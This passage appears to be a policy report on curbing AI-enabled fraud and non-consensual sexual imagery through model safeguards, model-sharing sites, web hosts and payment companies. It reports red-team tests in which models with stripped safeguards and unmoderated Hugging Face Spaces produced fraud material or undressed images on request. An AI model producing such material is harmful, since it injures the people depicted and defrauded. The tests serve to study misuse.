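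Safeguards made less difference when models were asked for information. The altered models scored 4 or more in 10.7% of these answers, compared with 7.5% for all models. When the questions sounded innocent, the highest-scoring model was Mistral Medium, which had its safeguards intact. This makes sense because much of what a fraudster wants to know is also useful to someone who trains staff to spot fraud.

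The study's findings are reassuring about the models it tested, but they have limits. It covered only text, not cloned voices or fake video. The researchers made little effort to get round the safeguards, and a determined criminal would try harder. They also relied on experts to judge what a web search would find instead of having people search. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

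A different approach is to look for a rise in crime after AI tools appeared. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this with two websites where people report abuse. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in attacks, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. For each they fitted this equation to the weekly number of reports:

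Reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × weeks since release + error

"After" is 0 before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the trend.

Luu and Samuel estimated that reported addresses on AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million a week, about 24% above the earlier trend, and that scam reports on Chainabuse jumped by 722 a week, or about 76%. Both jumps are statistically significant. On AbuseIPDB, the gap above the earlier trend then shrank by an estimated 16,670 addresses each week (β₃). Luu and Samuel call this trivial beside the initial jump, but over 47 weeks it would have cancelled about 780,000 of the 1.12 million. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. On Chainabuse, the gap widened after the initial jump.

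This is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the increase. Luu and Samuel's analysis assumes a break on one date, so anything else that changed at about that time would look like an effect of ChatGPT. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month, which gave scammers a large group of anxious customers to target. Luu and Samuel checked that the price of Bitcoin did not explain the result, but they did not include a comparison series of crimes that AI should not affect, which they note would strengthen the method. Criminals also probably did not take up a new chatbot fast enough to raise scam reports by three quarters almost at once. Neither website records whether an offender used AI.

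### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers cannot prevent much misuse, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that lures the recipient to a malicious link. The message may be an ordinary email about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model would have to refuse to write emails in order to refuse every phishing email. They conclude that defences belong mainly elsewhere, such as in email filters.

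The institute's test supports them on fraud. Mai and colleagues asked for the same information twice, once with a criminal purpose stated and once with a legitimate one. Stating a legitimate purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for ready-to-use material and 1.20 points for information. A longer conversation can reveal more about the user's intent. One model refused a question because the earlier ones suggested malicious intent, but it answered the same question on another run.

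The argument is much weaker for sexual images. A model can refuse to make a sexual image of a child whatever the context. It cannot check whether an adult in a photograph has consented, but few people have a lawful reason to digitally undress someone. Developers can therefore refuse all such requests with little loss to the public.

### The cost to lawful users

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the balance between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the misuse-use tradeoff. Restricting what a model can do, or who can use it, may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. They still think such restrictions are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the developer can target them narrowly.

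Refusing to undress real people in images seems to meet those conditions. Filtering all nudity from the training data is less targeted, because it also affects artists and adults who make sexual images with consent. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual and abusive images, and that some courts may protect consensual nudification as free speech. Refusing every question about how fraud works would be even worse, because banks, journalists and potential victims have reason to ask.

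### Open-weight substitutes

The remaining objection is that offenders refused by a closed model will use an open-weight one. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, but the gap matters only for offences that require the latest model. Older models are enough for making fake nudes. The Stable Diffusion family, which dates from 2022, was still a major source of images on the 4chan board. The altered Llama model that did best in the fraud test was small and already old.

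Kamachee and colleagues reply that added effort still deters people, especially the teenagers who commit much of this abuse. They point to online piracy, where one review found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the files. That evidence concerns search engines, so it applies to model developers only by analogy.

The surge of sexualised images made with Grok is more direct evidence. Nudify tools and open-weight models had been available for years, yet people made these images in huge numbers once they could do it by replying to a post on X. Some of them had probably used other tools before, but the surge was so large that it is unlikely to have been mostly abuse that moved to X from elsewhere. Refusals by a popular closed model therefore probably prevent a good deal of casual abuse, though they do little to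 stop someone who already has Stable Diffusion on their computer.

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters more for cybercrime, because finding and exploiting a new software vulnerability may take a more capable model than writing a scam email does. If the developer of a closed model withholds that ability, defenders have some months to fix their systems before an open-weight model catches up.

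## What happens when model-sharing sites and web hosts withdraw service?

People who run an open-weight image model at home usually get fine-tuned models for it, most of which are small add-on files called LoRAs, from model-sharing sites. A nudify site depends on the same kinds of companies as any other website. A cloud host runs its software, a content delivery network speeds up its pages and shields it from attacks, and a domain name company supplies its address. The site may also use a sign-in service from a firm such as Google, so that visitors can log in with an existing account.

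Any of these companies can withdraw service, but they differ in what they can see and in how much their withdrawal disrupts.

| Company | What it can see | What happens if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site that offers a file for download | The file, its description, sample images and download count, but not what people make with it | New users must find another source, and existing copies still work. |
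| Model-sharing site that lets visitors use a model in the browser | Potentially each request and result as well | The tool stops until someone runs it elsewhere. |
| Cloud host | The customer's account and public pages; it rarely inspects the pictures its computers process | The site goes offline until it moves. |
| Content delivery network | The site's traffic and public pages | The site becomes slower and easier to attack. |
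| Domain name company | The address and the details its owner gave | Visitors have to learn a new address. |
| Sign-on provider | Which accounts log in to which site | Users have to create a password. |

### The models Civitai removed

Civitai tightened its rules twice in spring 2025, partly because of pressure from payment companies. It introduced stricter content rules on 23 April. In May it banned models that reproduce real people, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had found nearly 35,000 such models, 96% of them of women, with close to 15 million downloads in total.

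Civitai gave uploaders brief notice before it deleted the models, and users made copies in that time. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 had reappeared there by July. The reporter found them using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, who had established that Civitai removed at least 50,000.

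About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore turned up on Hugging Face within two months. Others may have survived on private computers or other sites, and people probably copied the popular ones first, so the surviving models could account for much more than a tenth of actual use. The copies were harder to find than the originals. Many had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would miss them. Users had to know about a separate archive site that matched the old names to the new locations.

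Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at a much wider range of models. They combined the content policies of seven model-sharing sites into one list of prohibited or restricted uses, searched eight sites with 99 keywords such as "nudify", and used GPT-5 to classify the results based on their descriptions. They found 23,947 image models tailored for such uses as of May 2026, counting versions and copies separately.

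That total includes many models that are not deepfake tools, because Wang and colleagues counted a model if any one of the seven policies restricted its use. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude content, much of which probably shows imaginary characters, and 38% were for copying characters or styles that someone else owns. Only three of the policies restrict sexualised poses, the largest category, with 17,499 models. All seven restrict likenesses of real people, but they put only 935 models (4%) in that category. This is probably an undercount, because a search for words like "nudify" can miss a model titled with only a woman's name. Civitai had also deleted its real-person models a year earlier.

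Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models were mirrored, meaning copied from another site. But most of these come from a single archive, which publishes no content policy and whose 8,318 models are all copies. Without that archive, the share falls to about 9% (1,442 of 15,629).

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, the archive took in a large batch of models from Civitai. Nearly half of the study's models dating from that month arrived in the archive that day. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. The timing suggests a link to the rule change, but archivists may have copied the models without the developers' involvement. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so developers do not seem to have left.

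The archive also held 997 models that were no longer on Civitai, or 11.99% of its collection. This figure does not measure how many removed models survive, because a model that vanished everywhere would not be counted.

The 4chan study has better evidence that people go on using removed models. Cui and colleagues followed links from the board and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Almost all of the links (98.7%) led to one archive, which the researchers do not name. About 900 of the models shared through it (63%) had been deleted from their original site at least once and were still available. People may link to an archive because the original links no longer work, so 63% is probably too high for sexual models in general. But it shows that deletion had not put these models out of reach of people who make non-consensual images.

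### What Hugging Face did with the copies

The archive that Wang and colleagues studied is mostly an index of files stored on other sites. For about a quarter of its models, it linked to copies on Hugging Face, a total of 3,820 files uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections holding these files had no description or an empty one. This makes moderation harder because Hugging Face depends heavily on users to report bad content, and they can't report files they don't recognise as bad.

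Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models on the site that were plainly for making pornography of named celebrities. The publication sent Hugging Face the models' addresses, and the company removed some but left others up. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the material. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site hosted tools for making fake nudes of sitting members of Congress and a senior judge.

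Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms in late 2025 after warning the company that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. The new terms require uploaders to reduce that risk. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million, which makes the regulator a super-controller. The new terms cover child exploitation and pro-terror material but not sexual deepfakes of adults.

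Hugging Face also has Spaces, which let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it. In June 2026, AI Forensics tested nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The group also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs that 3% checked their results and none checked requests.

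AI Forensics then set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those (about 60% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The researchers could not know whether the people pictured had consented, but this pattern of use does not fit a general service that only a few people misuse.

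Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings on behalf of Democrats on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She noted that the company had reportedly called it technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst tools without checking every request. It does not refute the company's claim, because testing each tool is a different and much smaller job.

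Removal is similarly patchy for models that could help with cybercrime. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had stripped out their safeguards. The company removed one that its maker marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Researchers also use models like these, so the tag alone is a weaker reason for removal than the marketing.

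### Civitai's warnings on paid requests

Civitai can see what users request as well as the files they share, because it runs a marketplace of "bounties" where users offer payment for a model or image they want. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 that asked for a likeness of a real person, including 289 that asked for a woman. They classed 24 of the 323 as sexual and the other 299 as non-sexual.

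Civitai displayed a notice on some of these requests that only non-sexual images and non-commercial use were allowed, with a way for the person depicted to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual requests but only 58.3% of the sexual ones, where it mattered more. Because there were only 24 sexual requests, the 58.3% figure could be off by about 20 points in either direction, but the gap between the two percentages is unlikely to be due to chance.

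The notice is a measure to remove excuses, but the audit did not test whether it discouraged anyone. The audit does show that recognizing real people was not the main obstacle, because either Civitai's software or the requester had identified a real person in most of these cases. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties on the site when they wrote their paper.

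The non-sexual requests can also be harmful. Most bounties ask for a LoRA, and a LoRA that reproduces a woman's face for a portrait can reproduce it in pornography if the user combines it with a different model.

### Would checks before publication do more?

Cui and colleagues conclude that model-sharing sites should focus on keeping harmful models from being published, because deletion comes too late. This must be right for any single file, since nobody can copy a model that was never published. It is less clear how much abuse upload checks would prevent overall, because none of these studies compared a site that uses them with one that relies on removal. The archive figures also count only the models that survived, and most of the 50,000 in the Hugging Face figures may have become much harder to get.

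A check also has to recognise the problem from the file and its description. Some makers state it openly, and Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online personalities whose descriptions said the training pictures came from those people's social media accounts. Other makers disguise words like "porn" with symbols or use a generic name. When people checked a sample of GPT-5's classifications, it had been wrong about roughly one in eight of the uses it flagged, so a site that used those classifications to block uploads would refuse many permitted models.

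A site can avoid judging each maker's intentions by banning every model of a real person, as Civitai did. This also excludes satire, and two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face were of Vladimir Putin. Models trained on images of child sexual abuse are hard to inspect for a different reason, since an inspector must not generate such images to test whether the model can make them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's files and internal workings instead, but leaves the experiments to future work.

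The most practical check is for files that a site has already removed. Hash matching works for model files as well as images, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models that break their rules. Hugging Face could then refuse a file that Civitai had deleted, even if the uploader had renamed it. An uploader could defeat the check by altering each file slightly, but would have to do this for thousands of files, and the archive's users could no longer find them by hash. Suspending the busiest uploaders would also help, because so few accounts store the copies.

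Even a perfect check on models of real people would mostly protect celebrities. Of the sexual models that 4chan users shared, 864 reproduced a specific person, and 98.6% of those were of famous women. Cui and colleagues found that newer tools need only a single photograph and no special model of the person. Controls on general undressing models and on the services that run them therefore protect a classmate or colleague better. Such services are now commercial too. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of their models offered through two companies that run models for customers over the internet. Like a closed model's developer, these companies can check each request.

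### Nudify sites and their web hosts

Nudify sites usually run the model themselves, so a rule at the model-sharing site Civitai affects them only indirectly. The companies that keep them online have more direct leverage. In Indicator's audit of 85 nudify sites, 62 (73%) relied on Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 (62%) offered Google sign-on. Lakatos, the lead investigator, drew the Amazon or Cloudflare figure from the sites' source code. It covers both hosting and content delivery, and a site can do without content delivery more easily than hosting.

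Later in 2025, Indicator looked at ten of the most popular sites. Five used Cloudflare and six offered Google sign-on. These shares are lower than in the audit, but they are not evidence that the companies were withdrawing, because ten leading sites are not comparable with the full 85. The ten sites had more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. Indicator attributes the steady traffic partly to the technology companies that still serve the sites. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from these figures how far traffic would fall if the companies stopped.

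The few actual withdrawals have had discouraging results. MrDeepfakes closed after it lost a critical provider, but activity on three other large sites did not visibly fall. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* describes how OctoML, whose computers Civitai used to generate images, cut ties in December 2023 over reports of possible child sexual abuse material. By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month. The loss may have slowed its growth, but it plainly found another way to generate images.

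When one host drops one nudify site, it probably achieves little, because customers can easily switch to another site. If Amazon and Cloudflare refused all such sites at once, most of the market would have to move to other providers in the same few weeks, and casual customers might not search for the new addresses. Nobody has tried this, so its effect is unknown.

In Australia, the regulator eSafety formally warned the operator itself, a British company whose three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and the company blocked Australian users. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reports further withdrawals in 2026. The regulator expects fewer schoolchildren to become victims, but the number of blocked visits does not measure how many people switched to another service or disguised their location.

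### Should infrastructure firms judge content?

There are serious objections to asking companies like Cloudflare to decide what may stay online. They cannot remove one picture or one user from a customer's site, so when they act, they usually cut off the whole site, including its lawful content. They often know little about how people use the site. Its owner may get no hearing or explanation, and visitors have no say. Once a company has cut off one kind of site, governments and campaigners will ask it to cut off others. A handful of firms also serve so much of the web that their mistakes are hard to escape.

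Companies also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had removed models that made China's president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder cited a ban on political uses in the terms of some underlying software, and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models. Hugging Face inspects and describes the models it hosts far more closely than a domain name company inspects websites, so domain name companies would probably apply their rules even less consistently.

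A court, rather than a company, can decide whether to take a site offline. The US Justice Department seized the web addresses of a site that published sexual deepfakes of famous women after a federal judge found probable cause that they were being used to break the Take It Down Act. Such a warrant doesn't require a full trial, and the owner usually has no chance to object beforehand, but a judge independent of both the company and its critics has at least examined the evidence. The Act covers publishing the images, so it may not allow seizures against a nudify site that only makes them for private customers. Laws against the tools themselves, like Minnesota's, would fill that gap.

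The objection is weakest when a host refuses to serve a nudify site, because such a site advertises what it does and has few lawful users. Google takes an even smaller step when it withdraws its sign-on button, since the site stays online and users lose only a convenience. Civitai is a much harder case. Only about 7% of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected asked for a real person, and 0.5% for a sexual image of one. A host that cut off Civitai over those requests would also cut off millions of people who made no such request, even though Civitai could have deleted the requests itself.

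## Does cutting off payments stop sellers of abusive tools?

A site that loses its web host can often return within a day, but one that loses card payments may need weeks to restore them. Cutting off payments is therefore a promising way to control nudify sites and other sellers of abusive tools or images. The best evidence comes from the older trade in counterfeit medicines and software sold through spam email.

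### How a card payment reaches a website

A card payment involves at least five parties: the customer, the customer's bank, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012).

1. The customer enters a card number, and the site passes it to the seller's bank with the price.
2. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank.
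3. The customer's bank checks that the customer has the money. It can also see the seller's bank, the country and a code for the type of business. It then approves or refuses the payment.
4. A day or so later, the customer's bank pays the seller's bank, which passes the money on to the seller after deducting its fees.

Many sellers also use a payment processor, a company such as Stripe that handles the technical work and may sign up sellers on a bank's behalf.

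Only Visa and Mastercard reach most Western customers. Few of the thousands of banks knowingly accept what the industry calls high-risk business, such as pornography or online pharmacies. If customers dispute their payments and the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to cover the loss. Banks that accept this risk might charge a seller 10% or more of its revenue in fees, compared with under 2% for a low-risk shop. They commonly hold back another 10% for three to six months, and a seller accused of a crime can lose all of that money.

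### Tracing the money behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) measured how few banks the illicit trade in spam-advertised goods relied on. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and looked for sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then grouped the sites by affiliate programme, the business that ran the shops and paid independent spammers a commission.

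The researchers then placed more than 100 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer could tell them which bank had received each payment. Only 13 banks received the payments for the 76 purchases with full records.

| What the seller needs | Share held by the largest provider | How easily the seller can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Almost 40% | Often under $1, from any of about 900 accredited companies |
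| Web hosting | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month, from thousands of companies |
| Bank account for card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks, from the few banks willing to take the business |

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. That figure is weighted by the amount of spam, not by sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count heavily. It also assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, which the test purchases largely supported. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

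Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks on this short list. A few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. However, the researchers had not yet seen anyone try to cut the sellers off.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Researchers had a chance to study this within a year. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners agreed a complaints procedure with the card networks. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product and send the evidence to the network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine.

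Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using the reported account within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened on the researchers' next order after a seller stopped using an account, whether or not there had been a complaint.

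| Result of the next order | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) |
| Paid through another bank | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) |
| No further successful order | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers to other banks, which was costly because a seller could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue. But the table is much weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business. Medicine sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but with only 16 accounts in the complaint group, the difference could be due to chance. Some orders may also have failed only because the seller recognised the researchers.

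The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. One programme told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it covered every software programme and pursued each new account, so even banks accustomed to high-risk business had no reason to accept these sellers. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicines trade was larger and more profitable.

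### How the sellers adapted

Surviving sellers tried to keep out test buyers. Some medicine programmes telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of their driving licence. This also put off real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products but kept selling other companies' software through the same banks, because only a brand's owner could complain about its sale.

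Other sellers disguised their business. In 2010 about 10% of the medicine payments carried the wrong business code, and by mid-2012 the share was closer to 70%. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

Sellers who could no longer take any card payments tried Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently with little success. That finding may not hold today, because cryptocurrency is much easier to buy than it was in 2012.

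Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, are a second precedent and a closer parallel to nudify sites than pharmacies are. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against booters' payment accounts could limit their activities and make accepting payments riskier.

### Civitai and Tensor.Art

Payment companies have had their most visible effect on AI-enabled abuse at Civitai, a model-sharing site that sells memberships and an on-site currency for generating images. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. At that stage it still allowed models of real people, but it stopped users from making money from them and made them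 harder to find.

The changes did not satisfy the processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, Civitai told users that card payments would end that Friday, but the processor stopped serving the site a day early. Civitai blamed companies that treat AI sites as high-risk, especially sites with user-made sexual content, even when that content is legal. It promised cryptocurrency payments within the week, American bank transfers the week after and a new card processor the following month.

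Users asked why Civitai did not reverse the April rules, since they had failed. Civitai replied that other processors required those rules before they would talk to it. On the day card payments were due to end, it also banned models of real people, calling the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", as 404 Media reported. The processor that left had therefore given up its influence over Civitai, while the companies that might replace it had gained influence.

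This is good evidence that payment companies can act as super-controllers. Civitai had kept allowing models of real people even though journalists had been reporting since 2023 that people used its models to make sexual images of real women. But Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act, so payment companies probably weren't the only reason for the ban. The ban left many copies of the models in circulation, including the thousands that reappeared on Hugging Face.

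Civitai banned fictional fetish content a month before it banned AI models of real people. This order suggests that payment processors were at least as worried about distasteful fantasy as about images with real victims.

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, disabled its tool for importing models from Civitai and "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity content. It blamed mandatory requirements from credit card organisations, according to 404 Media (2025). Pressure on one site had thus spread to an obvious substitute, as it did in the software campaign. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* said makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them.

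### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They pointed out that sellers of deepfake tools displayed these companies' logos on their websites (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked each company to explain how it identified such sellers and blocked payments to them, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for sellers instead of waiting for reports.

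The letter carried no penalty. The Take It Down Act doesn't seem to provide one either, because it covers platforms that host users' content or publish non-consensual intimate images, as Payments Dive explains. Florida's attorney general did not sign the letter, and a spokesperson said that "more needs to be done".

Mastercard responded that it had "zero tolerance" for unlawful activity and investigated specific cases that it saw or heard about. It did not promise to search for sellers. The other five companies did not immediately comment, and there is little public evidence of what any of the six has changed since.

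The surge of sexualised images from Grok in January 2026 was an early test. After X restricted image generation through its Grok account to paying subscribers, anyone who used that route to make a sexualised image had paid for access. Critics called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted the case with the card companies' long record of policing images of child sexual abuse. X is far more awkward for a card network to cut off than a nudify site, because doing so would also block payments from subscribers who don't make such images.

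Sellers of finished deepfakes also remained in business. In September 2026, more than a year after the letter, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the web addresses of 12 sites that sold sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people. The case does not show that the card networks had handled payments for these sites.

Courts may do more than letters to change payment companies' incentives. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face claims that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*. The ruling did not find Visa liable. The next month, a gambling case in Florida named five payment companies as defendants, according to Lucy (2026) in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit*. If either case succeeds, payment companies will have a stronger reason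 to drop risky customers, including lawful ones.

### What nudify sites earn and how customers pay

Lakatos and Indicator audited 85 nudify sites and estimated that the industry turns over millions of dollars, which they believe is the first such estimate. They reviewed each site by hand to see how it made money, and added data from several outside services. Because the estimate was made from outside the businesses, it is a better guide to the trade's rough scale than to its exact size. It does show that many customers are willing to pay, and cutting off payments can only work if they are.

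The audit also found that some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to accept credit cards, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Coinbase and Mercuryo sell cryptocurrency, so the payment may appear to the card network only as a cryptocurrency purchase. This would hide the site behind another business, as the car rental account did for the software seller.

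Test purchases could reveal these arrangements, but someone has to make the purchases. Brand owners had a financial reason to investigate counterfeiters and a recognised right to complain, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself seldom knows which site made it. A regulator, a charity or the card networks themselves could buy from these sites instead. They could use an AI-generated photograph rather than a real woman's, as AI Forensics did when it tested tools on Hugging Face.

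### Offenders who do not buy or sell

Payment controls don't affect free tools, models that people run at home, or the 4chan volunteers who make fakes on request. Nobody has measured what share of fake nudes involves a payment.

Some customers also pay in ways that a card network can't easily single out. For example, a nudify tool sold as a phone app may collect its money through the app store.

Cutting off payments, like closing websites, would probably deter mostly casual customers. If a site accepts only cryptocurrency, a teenager with a debit card may give up, or may find a free tool instead. The measure could therefore shrink the commercial trade considerably but prevent a much smaller share of the abuse.

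### Lawful work that loses its payments

Payment companies that can cut off a nudify site can also cut off any other online business, and they have often done this to sellers of lawful sexual content. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe banned adult businesses while processing payments for Civitai and Mage.Space. Mage.Space let subscribers generate sexual images for $4 or $15 a month, and people used it to make sexual images of celebrities, which its rules forbade. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry trade group, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said that Stripe had banned them. The survey comes from an interested party, but Stripe's published policy did exclude pornography. 404 Media later reported that Stripe had also cut off WishTender, a gift service used by dominatrixes, while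 still serving both AI sites.

A single decision to cut off payments can affect a large amount of lawful material. Pornhub removed millions of videos and tightened its checks within days of Visa and Mastercard withdrawing in 2020. Payment Expert (2026) cites this as proof that payment pressure works, but many of the removed videos were presumably lawful.

In 2025 payment companies pressured two video game shops, Steam and Itch.io. Steam removed hundreds of games, mostly on themes such as incest that few people defended. Itch.io, which has a much smaller staff, removed some games and excluded every game marked as sensitive from its search results. The hidden games included *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager with an eating disorder. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's games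 department, said nobody was sure what the forbidden categories included. She called the result an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency".

Itch.io's response was understandable, because a shop that could lose all its income will remove too much rather than too little, especially if the rule is vague and the deadline short. The harm therefore extends beyond the work the payment company wanted removed. The affected artists have no contract with that company, so they have nobody obvious to appeal to.

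This objection is serious, and the attorneys general did not answer it in their letter. They wrote that they respected free speech rights under the First Amendment, and asked for voluntary action "rather than potentially implicate those rights". But a private company's voluntary action is much harder to challenge in court than a government ban.

### Notice, narrow categories and appeals

Defenders of payment controls can reply that these faults come from how companies have used their power, and that better procedures would limit the damage. A card network could define the forbidden category narrowly, for example as tools sold for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Adult performers, WishTender and *Consume Me* would all fall outside it. The network could also tell a seller which product broke which rule, allow time to remove it, and let the seller appeal to someone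 who was not involved in the decision.

The counterfeit complaints had some of these features. Each began with a documented purchase and concerned a particular seller's account, and trademark law gave a fairly clear test of what was forbidden. Laws against nudify services, like Minnesota's, could provide a similar test for AI tools.

But precise rules are easier to evade. The two software programmes that dropped only the complaining company's products kept their banks, and a nudify site could relabel itself as a swimwear editor. A long notice period would also give a seller time to open another account. Payment companies could suspend payments immediately when a site openly advertises undressing people, and hear its appeal afterwards. They could give notice first to a mixed site such as Civitai or Itch.io, because cutting it off would harm many lawful users.

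This seems a reasonable compromise, but payment companies have little commercial reason to adopt it. A small adult business brings in little revenue and carries a higher risk of disputed payments, so dropping it is cheaper than hearing its appeal. Someone would probably have to require these safeguards. The attorneys general could have asked for them in the letter that urged the companies to be more aggressive.

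## Can app stores, search engines and advertisers keep abusive tools out of reach?

Payment controls don't affect free tools, and many nudify sites give new users a few free images, so a teenager can make a fake nude of a classmate without paying. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. A teenager still has to find a tool, however, and if he is merely curious, a search that returns nothing may be enough to stop him. When websites closed, casual users gave up more readily than committed ones.

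### How people reach nudify sites

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Together the sites had about 40 million visitors a month, although someone who used two sites was probably counted twice. The table shows how visitors reached the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

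| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, for example by typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

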